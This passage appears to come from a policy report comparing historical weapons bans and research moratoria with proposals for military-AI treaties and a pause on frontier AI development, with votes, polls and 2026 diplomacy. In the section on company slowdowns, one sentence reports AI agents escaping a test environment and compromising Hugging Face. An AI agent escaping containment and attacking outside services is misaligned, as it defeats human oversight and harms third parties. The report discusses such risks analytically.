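The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty, but they signed no agreement to stop. Each refrained as long as the others did, and relied on seismographs and air samples to catch a violation. These methods could detect large explosions but might miss small ones underground. France was not part of the arrangement and tested its first bomb in February 1960.

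At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced it would resume nuclear testing, and on 1 September it exploded a bomb. It carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever set off. It could hardly have done so without preparing during the halt. The United States resumed testing within two weeks of the first Soviet test.

The halt had still prevented almost three years of tests by the three powers. They kept negotiating after it ended, and in 1963 they agreed to ban all tests except those underground. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found no clear violation of any test-ban treaty. Sensors that can detect explosions from far away have helped maintain this record.

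The recombinant DNA pause is the best-known case of scientists halting their own work. In July 1974, American biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that the experiments might create bacteria with new resistance to antibiotics or with genes from cancer viruses. Nobody inspected the laboratories, but no violation has come to light.

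The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. From 1976, American researchers had to follow similar rules to receive federal grants for this work.

This pause was unusually easy to keep because few laboratories had the technique, most of them depended on public money, and the scientists knew each other. Genentech, one of the first companies founded to exploit the method, dates from 1976. The pause did not extend to secret military laboratories, and Soviet weapons scientists were starting to work on genetically modified pathogens at about the same time.

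Some temporary bans last longer than planned. In 1992 the United States banned the export of anti-personnel mines for one year, then kept extending the ban. It lasted until late 2024, when the government announced that it would send mines to Ukraine. For most of those three decades, the United States lost little by not selling mines.

### Why some restrictions held

Scharre and Lamberth think a weapon's military value matters most in whether states will give it up. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, but the states that have them keep them because no other weapon does the same job. Military value is not always decisive, however. Gas still has some use, since it forces an enemy to fight in masks that make it hard to see, breathe and aim, but most governments decided that this advantage was not worth suffering gas attacks in return.

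A treaty most needs a way to detect violations when a state can build the weapon in secret. The Soviet biological weapons programme survived for two decades partly because nobody had the right to inspect its laboratories. A treaty can work without inspectors if other governments can see violations for themselves. Battleships are hard to hide, for example, and soldiers usually know when they have been attacked with gas.

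The number of countries involved also matters. The Cold War missile treaties had long, complicated rules, but only two governments had to agree on them, and they applied in peacetime. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019 after Russia violated it. Both sides had also become worried about China's missiles, which the treaty did not cover.

Japan's rulers brought gunmaking under central control from 1607 and ordered so few guns that firearms almost disappeared from the country's armies for about 250 years. This restraint lasted while Japan faced no serious foreign threat. When American warships arrived in 1853 with guns that fired 64-pound shot, Japan's coastal cannon were two centuries old and fired shot of six to eight pounds. A country that paused AI development alone could not count on a similar lack of foreign threats.

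Whether a ban was legally binding seems to have mattered surprisingly little. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, while the United States and the Soviet Union held back from an arms race in anti-satellite weapons without any formal agreement. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that governments at war fear an enemy's response more than legal consequences. This is a judgement from case histories, which cannot show what would have happened without the treaties. But it is a reason to doubt that a commitment on AI would work much better just because it was binding, and a treaty may help more by setting a limit that every side can recognise.

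### Where AI fits, and where it does not

Most humanitarian-law rules for AI would resemble the old rules on submarines and bombing. They would let an army use targeting software in some circumstances and forbid it in others, and officers would have to tell the difference during a war. Scharre and Lamberth think that "no AI" could never be as clear a rule as "no gas". They compare such a ban to asking late nineteenth-century armies to do without industrialisation.

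A ban on autonomous weapons that attack people would be a much clearer rule, and in that respect closer to the ban on gas. But, as with Samsung's guard robots, inspectors could not tell from the hardware what the software does, and a government could install new code as soon as they left. Fear of retaliation would be a weak deterrent if neither side could tell whether a drone that attacked it was autonomous.

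One way to make cheating easier to spot is to restrict something visible. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Cold War negotiators used the same method when they banned whole classes of missiles instead of only the nuclear-armed ones. The drawback is that armies must also give up weapons that nobody objected to.

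A pause on training would be easier to check than a ban on software, because large data centres are easier to find than germ laboratories and could be inspected as chemical plants are. But once developers needed far fewer chips, an undeclared cluster in an ordinary building would be about as hard to detect as Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme.

A treaty's numerical limit can also become obsolete. In 1868 European governments banned explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams, to stop armies from using exploding bullets on people. Armies now routinely use lighter explosive ammunition against equipment, although they have mostly respected the ban's purpose. A cap on training compute could become obsolete in the same way, and its purpose would be less protected, because a developer who stayed under the cap might still produce the kind of model it was meant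 to prevent.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a closer precedent for a cap. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their largest warships to avoid a costly arms race. They could watch each other's shipyards, and the limits lasted until 1936, when Japan, which resented its smaller share, let them expire. But the tonnage limits left out cruisers, and navies competed in building those instead, much as AI companies might shift their efforts to whatever a cap did not cover.

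The comparison with weapons treaties is weakest for civilian use. The chemical and biological weapons conventions ban activities according to their purpose. Phosgene, for example, was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics, so factories may produce it as long as it is not meant for use as a weapon. A pause on AI could not rely on that distinction and would have to stop peaceful work too, because loss of control does not depend on what the developer intended.

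The Chemical Weapons Convention already covers private companies, because each party must pass laws that bind its own industry and admit inspectors to its plants. But chemical companies did not depend on nerve gas for their income, and the treaty left their main business alone. A pause on AI development would prohibit the leading AI companies from building their next product. The biologists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 gave up a few months of research, and their field did not yet have investors.

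Péczeli (2024) argues in *The Washington Quarterly* that arms control can manage competition in emerging technologies, including AI, but cannot limit their development. These cases mostly fit her view. The bans on biological and chemical weapons did cover development, but by then the leading powers had studied these weapons for decades, and many had concluded that they could do without them. None of the treaties stopped rival powers from developing a new technology that they all considered valuable in both war and commerce. These cases do not rule out a pause on AI, because governments that believed superintelligence could kill their own citizens would have a reason to stop that they never had with mines or lasers.

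The older treaties offer little guidance on how a pause on AI development should end. Finke examined eight agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none set conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse; they mainly cover how a single state can leave. Temporary halts are more instructive. The nuclear test moratorium ended when one government, which had bombs ready to test, decided it had waited long enough. The recombinant DNA pause ended once scientists had worked out safety rules to replace it.

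## Would governments accept binding humanitarian-law rules for AI?

Almost every government accepts that humanitarian law applies to military AI, but they disagree about whether to add new binding rules, which the United States and Russia oppose. Agreement on existing law is weak evidence that states would accept new rules, because a government gives up nothing by affirming duties it already has.

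### What states already agree on

Most negotiations have been about autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons there in 2014, and a group of governmental experts has led the work since 2017.

Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of a Swedish research institute's yearbook, that all members of the expert group agree that humanitarian law applies to these weapons. The members also agree that humans must stay responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, but neither principle requires an army to do anything new.

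The experts still haven't agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. In 2025, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description. Most other states wanted to drop it, because whether a weapon kills depends on how an army uses it, and the word might exempt machines that only injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, since a broader description might include ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" could make the rules too narrow. Bruun and colleagues see these arguments as a dispute over which weapons a future agreement would not cover.

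The members came closer to agreement on human control, but they disagreed about its legal status. Most endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which lets the amount of control vary with the circumstances. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC think humanitarian law already requires such control, even though no treaty mentions it. The United States regards it as useful guidance for obeying the law, but not as a legal duty, so it would see a treaty requiring human control as creating a new rule.

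### The two-tier proposal

Support has grown for a treaty with two tiers. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that armies cannot use in compliance with humanitarian law, and regulate all the others. States disagree about which weapons belong in each tier.

If the prohibited tier covers only weapons that nobody could use lawfully, it adds little, because the law already bars armies from using them. The ICRC and the UN want to go further. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes the two bans they want, one on weapons whose operator cannot predict the result of using force and one on weapons that target people, including enemy soldiers.

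| System | Ban limited to what existing law forbids | ICRC's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Drone with unpredictable effects among civilians | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Drone that reliably picks out and attacks enemy soldiers | Regulated | Prohibited |
| Weapon that circles until it detects a radar, then attacks it | Regulated | Regulated |
| Software that suggests targets for an officer to approve | Not covered | Not covered |

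For the regulated weapons, the ICRC has suggested limits on the kinds of target, the area and duration of an attack, and where an army may use them. It also wants a human to be able to supervise the weapons and switch them off. For example, a commander could use the radar-hunting weapon at sea for an hour, but perhaps not over a city for a day.

The ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be the largest addition to existing law, and the ICRC's argument for it is partly moral. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Anyone who accepts this will want the ban however accurate the weapons become, but people who care mainly about civilian deaths will want to know how the weapons compare with soldiers, and may prefer regulation to a ban.

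Neither version of the treaty would cover decision-support systems, such as Lavender in Gaza and Maven in the war on Iran, because a person approves each attack. Even if these negotiations succeeded completely, existing law alone would still govern much of the current military use of AI.

### How one state can block a treaty

The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a proposal. They last adopted a protocol in 2003, on unexploded munitions left behind after a war. Klare (2022) reports in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* that the December 2021 review conference ended without binding controls, after eight years of discussion.

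In 2023 the members gave the experts three years to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The same year, the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC asked political leaders to negotiate a binding treaty by 2026. By September 2025 the draft had progressed well enough that Brazil delivered a joint statement for 42 members, including France, Germany and Pakistan, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of it. The statement did not specify a binding agreement either.

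The ICRC judged the experts' 2026 draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for treaty negotiations. In a June paper, the ICRC (2026) urged states to use that year's review conference to start negotiating a new protocol. It repeated the appeal with the UN in August, and the two called the conference "the clearest path available" to binding rules (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*).

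### The November 2026 conference

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had already proposed allowing two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States proposed a five-year discussion of voluntary guidelines, and Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda.

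| | Time allowed | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-country proposal | 25 days of talks in 2027 | Draft protocol |
| Schialer's proposal | 30 days of talks over 2027 and 2028 | Draft protocol |
| American proposal | Five years | Voluntary guidelines |
| What the conference agreed | Two years, 2027 and 2028 | An instrument that may or may not be binding |

The talks were due to end on Friday 20 November but ran until about 4:30 on Saturday morning, when diplomats announced the compromise to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the expert group will draft the provisions and then recommend whether they should become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

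The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the UN talks, called the agreement to hold more talks a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, was a little more cautious, calling it a "significant achievement" but saying people could see it as a glass half full or half empty (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding agreement.

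The experts now have to write an instrument rather than a list of elements for one, which is some progress. But any member can still insist in 2028 that the instrument be voluntary. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had urged states beforehand to reject any mandate that left the outcome open, calling it "a meaningless waste of resources", as Løvold reported. The states that wanted a treaty accepted such a mandate anyway, because under the consensus rule the alternative was probably no mandate.

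A protocol binds only the states that ratify it, so the United States and Russia could have let other states negotiate one and then declined to join. They probably resist negotiations because a treaty could affect them even if they never joined. It would give allies a reason to refuse joint operations that used prohibited weapons, and if enough states followed its rules, lawyers might eventually argue that the rules had become customary law.

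### Votes at the United Nations

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so votes there give a better picture of what most governments want. The Assembly's resolutions on these weapons are not binding. Each goes first to a disarmament committee and then to the full Assembly.

| Vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, November 2025 | AI in the command of nuclear weapons | 115 | 8 | 44 | United States, Russia and six others |
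| Assembly, December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Assembly, December 2025 | Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Committee, October 2026 | Autonomous weapons | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Support for the resolutions on autonomous weapons has barely changed since 2023, when 164 states backed the first one. The main change is that the United States voted for the 2024 resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI, then against the 2025 resolutions on both subjects, after Donald Trump had returned to office.

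These majorities do not show how many governments want a treaty. In October 2026 the 163 states asked the convention's members to negotiate "an instrument" without specifying that it should be binding, so a government that wanted only voluntary guidelines could vote in favor. During the November conference the campaign published a smaller count under the title *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and JURIST describes those 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. *The Guardian* put the number pushing for a new law at more than 100, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Some of the gap from 163 exists because the UN has 193 members and the convention only 128, but support for binding rules is still clearly narrower than the Assembly votes suggest.

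Discussion of military AI beyond autonomous weapons is at a much earlier stage. In its December 2025 resolution, the Assembly scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026, open to every UN member and to companies, scholars and campaigners. Participants were to share views on a report by the secretary-general, but had no mandate to negotiate rules. Only 31 states submitted views for that report, compared with 73 for a similar report on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues take the difference as a sign that governments have less developed positions on AI in general. The UN has also created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but both deal only with non-military uses.

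### Declarations that few states will sign

Governments have also tried voluntary declarations. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI, and the United States and China both endorsed the statement from the 2023 meeting in The Hague. China declined to endorse the next statement, in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China both declined. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* suggests that their refusal made other countries more hesitant.

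Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", a situation in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to. Suppose two rival armies must each decide whether to limit their use of AI, and score the results as follows:

| | Rival limits its AI | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| **We limit our AI** | 3 for us, 3 for them | 0 for us, 4 for them |
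| **We do not** | 4 for us, 0 for them | 1 for us, 1 for them |

Suppose two rival governments are each deciding whether to limit their AI. If one limits its AI, the other scores 4 by refusing and 3 by joining in. If one refuses, the other scores 1 by also refusing and 0 by limiting its AI alone. Each does better by refusing whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. A treaty could change this if each side could see the other's violations and respond, but targeting software is hard to inspect.

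The dilemma applies only to limits that put an army at a military disadvantage. In the invented town, an army that attacked everyone its software flagged would waste five strikes in six on civilians, so it would have a military reason to check its targets whatever the enemy did. A ban on drones that choose their own targets would take away a military advantage, because such drones can keep working when the enemy jams their radio links. Governments should therefore find it easier to agree on better testing and verification than on giving up a class of weapon.

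The A Coruña result still fits poorly with that view, because most of the countries present did not sign the declaration even though it was voluntary. By contrast, 133 states supported the December 2026 declaration in Jordan, which included a political promise to keep military AI under human control but mostly reaffirmed the Geneva Conventions.

### Why the large military powers hold back

**The United States** prefers voluntary norms, and launched its own non-binding declaration on military AI in 2023. It now objects to more than binding rules, and has opposed a UN resolution that arranged a three-day meeting. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". A government that objects to a meeting is unlikely to accept inspectors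 reading its targeting records. But the American position has changed before, and another administration might return to supporting at least the talks.

**Russia** argues that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. If the first argument were its only objection, Russia would lose little by accepting a treaty that repeated existing law. ABC News reports that both Russia and the United States want to keep their freedom to develop these weapons, and Russia's refusal even to negotiate suggests the same. Russia may also fear that negotiators would start by restating the law and then add to it.

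**China** is between the two camps. It has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. But a paper it submitted in 2022 defines the unacceptable weapons so narrowly that hardly any would qualify. They would have to be lethal, act without any human involvement, kill indiscriminately, learn on their own and be impossible to switch off once launched, so an army could avoid the ban by adding an off switch. China abstained in the Assembly's 2025 vote on autonomous weapons.

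**India** voted against the first resolution in 2023 and has called a binding treaty premature. It wants a narrow description of the weapons, and it has asked whether a rule on human control would apply to a weapon's design as well as its use. Applying the rule to design could require outside scrutiny of a country's weapons industry.

The states that want a treaty reply that nobody wrote the laws of war with automated targeting decisions in mind. Many of them are also unlikely to win a race to build these weapons, so they would give up less under a ban than the United States, Russia or China would. This helps explain why so many small and medium-sized states support a ban, though it does not make their legal argument wrong.

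### A treaty without the great powers

States that want binding rules could negotiate them without waiting for consensus, either through the General Assembly, which can decide by vote, or outside the UN, as supporters of the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions ban did. Bruun and colleagues expected these options to become more attractive if the talks in Geneva failed. Belgium had warned that failure would "significantly weaken" confidence in the convention, but the two-year mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028.

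Such a treaty is probably achievable. Several of the 42 states that Brazil spoke for, including France, Germany, Italy and Sweden, have large arms industries, so their participation would give the treaty some influence. It could also include the ban on targeting people, since the states that most oppose the ban would not be negotiating the treaty. Countries that joined could require their own companies to follow the rules in peacetime.

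But it would not bind the armies whose conduct has caused the most concern. American forces were probably responsible for the strike on the school in Minab, Israel used Lavender in Gaza, and Ukrainian investigators blame Russia for the autonomous drone in Zaporizhzhia. The United States, Israel and Russia all voted against the October 2026 resolution. The landmine treaty is also an uncomfortable precedent, because five parties left it when they felt threatened by Russia, which had never joined.

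Humanitarian law is therefore the feasible route only in some forms. States will readily confirm that existing law covers AI, and perhaps 100 of them would negotiate new binding rules. After more than a decade of talks, neither the United States nor Russia has shown any sign that it would accept rules that go beyond existing law.

### A moratorium on AI targeting

Human Rights Watch, whose 2012 report called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, has also called for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting until states have agreed rules for it. The moratorium would halt one military use of AI but leave companies free to train any model they liked. It is meant to stop armies from relying on the software while governments work out what humanitarian law requires of them, much as Heyns proposed for autonomous weapons in 2013.

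The moratorium would cover the decision-support systems that the Geneva talks leave out. Under it, an army could not have attacked someone because they were on Lavender's list, even if an officer had approved each name. How much else it would stop depends on the meaning of "basis". If software flags a building and an analyst then confirms from independent evidence that it is a military headquarters, the basis for the attack is arguably the analyst's evidence. Read strictly, the moratorium would forbid using software even to draw up the first list, and would also rule out systems that might detect a school on an old target list.

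A government could adopt this moratorium immediately, without waiting for a consensus in Geneva. The moratorium would also be easier to reverse than a ban on a weapon, because the country would still have the software and the people trained to use it. Other states would struggle to verify compliance, because they could not see how an army had chosen its targets.

The armies that depend most on AI targeting have the strongest reasons to refuse binding rules. American forces, for example, could hardly have kept up the pace of their strikes on Iran without software. The moratorium would also put little pressure on governments that oppose new rules. A state could ignore it and keep blocking negotiations without giving anything up, while the states that observed it would go without AI targeting until their rivals agreed to talk.

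## Would governments accept a pause on AI development?

Neither the United States nor China supports a pause on AI development. President Trump has repeatedly rejected the idea, and Chinese leaders talk about keeping AI under human control but not about stopping its development. Outside government, a pause has far more support than it had in 2023, including among people who build the most advanced models.

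### Who wants a pause, and which kind

PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute want governments to prohibit the riskiest AI development until someone shows that it is safe. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research led to modern AI, signed the institute's Statement on Superintelligence. Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice also signed it, so support crosses party lines.

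In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to impose one until Congress passed safeguards. The moratorium would slow the growth of computing power but would not limit what companies do with the chips they have.

Data centres are an easier political target than training runs because voters can object to a building site near their homes without having a view on superintelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that worries about electricity bills and jobs had made AI a central issue in the November midterm elections.

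Staff at the AI companies have mostly asked for the ability to pause rather than for a pause. In July 2026, 1,224 of them signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier, which OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, because AI systems might start designing their successors faster than anyone could understand. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Anthropic had already called for "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

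Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that some insiders want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, but they are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how many people want training to stop.

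Another option under debate is to keep future models for internal use. That would protect the public from misuse but would not prevent a loss of control inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

The companies have also slowed some of their own work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI was delaying its Astra model over cybersecurity risks. OpenAI released the model on 3 September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused parts of its development after its agents escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Later in September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a slowdown. Each company set its own terms and could resume at any time.

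In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws urged the leading developers to coordinate the pace of their work until safety research caught up.

### What the polls measure

Most Americans say they want AI to develop more slowly, but the size of the majority depends on the question.

| Poll | Sample | What people were choosing | For | Against |
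|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% | 13% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | A pause on some AI research, with a neutral answer available | 51% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | Slowing AI development down or speeding it up | 72% | 8% |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or developing it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
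| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever, against fast development with few rules | 64% | 5% |

The two polls from April 2023 covered much the same proposal, but support differed by 18 percentage points. A fifth of Rethink Priorities' respondents chose the neutral answer, which explains part of the gap. Among people who took a side, though, support was 84% in YouGov's poll and 67% in Rethink Priorities'. YouGov first told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause and feared "profound risks to society and humanity", which may have encouraged people to agree.

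Gallup got the highest figure, 80%, by asking about rules rather than a halt, so its figure includes people who want safety tests but would never stop development. The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who would allow superhuman AI once it was proven safe with people who would never allow it, and the institute campaigns for the policy it asked about. Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026) cites a more recent poll in which 68% backed a bill to slow AI down, but that figure means little without knowing how the pollster described the bill.

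None of these questions covered whether people would still want a slowdown if China did not slow down, or how much they care about the issue. A government can safely ignore a large majority that votes on other issues, so the anger over data centres may put more pressure on politicians than the support for a slowdown measured here.

### Rivalry and military interest

Supporters and opponents of a pause both worry that China would not stop. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced his company's slowdown, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk" (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). American companies have the same worry about each other. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they increasingly agree that a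 slowdown may be necessary, but any company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind.

Trump treats the American lead as a reason to refuse even joint limits. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said after meeting Xi Jinping in September, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). A pause that both countries obeyed would preserve the American lead, but it would also give China time to build its own supply of advanced chips. If China cheated, the United States might not find out until it had fallen behind.

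The United States can already slow China by restricting chip exports, so it has less reason to bargain over a mutual slowdown. China wants those restrictions lifted. The dispute was still unresolved in November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). A pause would stop the United States from pulling further ahead of China, but it could also keep China in second place.

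The armed forces are another obstacle to a pause because they want better models. After the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over its two restrictions, OpenAI announced within hours that it would supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026). Having punished Anthropic for restricting how its models could be used, the US government is unlikely to forbid all suppliers from building better ones.

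### Money and competition law

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on data centres and equipment, as The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. Anthropic had committed about $895 billion, according to Fortune's November report on the company's securities filing. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, so the company needs to grow very quickly to pay for them.

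Those data centres would keep some of their value during a pause on training, since companies could still use them to run existing models for customers. But investors paid for growth that depends partly on better models. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the boom has also raised share prices and the value of many Americans' investments. A president who imposed a pause would probably get the blame for a fall in the stock market.

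Competition law is a problem for companies that want to slow down together. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a joint promise not to train better models could count as such an agreement. A safety motive may not excuse it, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

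On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. To win, they must prove an actual agreement, because companies may lawfully make similar decisions separately. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

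Antitrust law would not prevent the government from imposing a pause. A company that stops because the law requires it has not made an agreement with its competitors, and American courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government to act. Antitrust law therefore makes a voluntary pause harder but gives companies another reason to ask for a compulsory one.

### The case for carrying on

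The moral argument against a pause is that delay would also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI would eventually prevent 5% of those deaths through better medicine, each year of delay would result in about 3 million more deaths.

Supporters of a pause can reply with the same arithmetic. About 8 billion people are alive today, so lowering the chance of human extinction by 0.04 percentage points would save about 3 million lives on average. A year's pause that lowered the risk by more than that would be worth it, even without counting future generations. ABC News reports that a senior safety researcher at Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at 10%. If he is right, the pause would need to remove only about 1/270 of that risk.

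The case for a pause depends on whether the danger is real and whether waiting reduces it. Trump thinks the danger isn't real and has compared the warnings to what he calls hoaxes, including climate change. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have played down the fears and said that each company is responsible for the safety of its own products, as Rugaber and colleagues reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (2026). A more moderate opponent could agree that there is some risk but doubt that researchers would learn much about controlling powerful models while nobody was allowed to build them.

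Another objection is that a government enforcing a pause would have to monitor every large cluster of chips and perhaps some research, and might use those powers for other purposes. A pause would also protect companies that already have strong models, because they could keep selling them while new competitors could not train anything better. Supporters can point out that Anthropic and OpenAI also have a great deal to lose from a pause, but the inspectors' powers would still need limits.

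### What Trump and Xi have said

Trump's statements are harder to interpret because he has renamed the technology. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September he told the United Nations that American government documents would call AI "super intelligence", and promised to encourage it rather than rein it in. The naming order binds only federal agencies, according to *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

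On 6 November Trump said he was "100 percent in favor" of super intelligence (Previty 2026, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*). He may have meant AI in general rather than systems that far exceed human abilities. The remark created no policy, but it fits his promise in September never to "stifle" the technology.

When Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, however, Trump said that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). He did not explain what the guardrails would be, and China's official record of the meeting adds little.

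Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Even if both governments keep this promise, it would limit only how armies use AI, not what anyone builds. It is also vague, since "involved" could mean approving each strike or only switching the system on.

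The two governments had reached a more definite agreement at their September summit in Washington. It set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents, but it does not commit either government to restrict anything. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

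On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves very rapidly, adopts aims people never intended and endangers humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said that no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk. But the essay does not commit the Chinese government to anything, and jacquesthibs points out that it does not call for slowing down and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

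A government that thought the danger imaginary would have no reason to join a pause. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), however, describes Chinese policymakers preparing for some of the risks that worry American researchers. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that China's official AI safety framework also warns that AI may begin to accelerate its own progress. But Beijing has dismissed some foreign warnings as "fearmongering" and, according to Thorbecke, sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. American diplomats would therefore have to offer limits that applied equally to American companies.

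### Weaker demands

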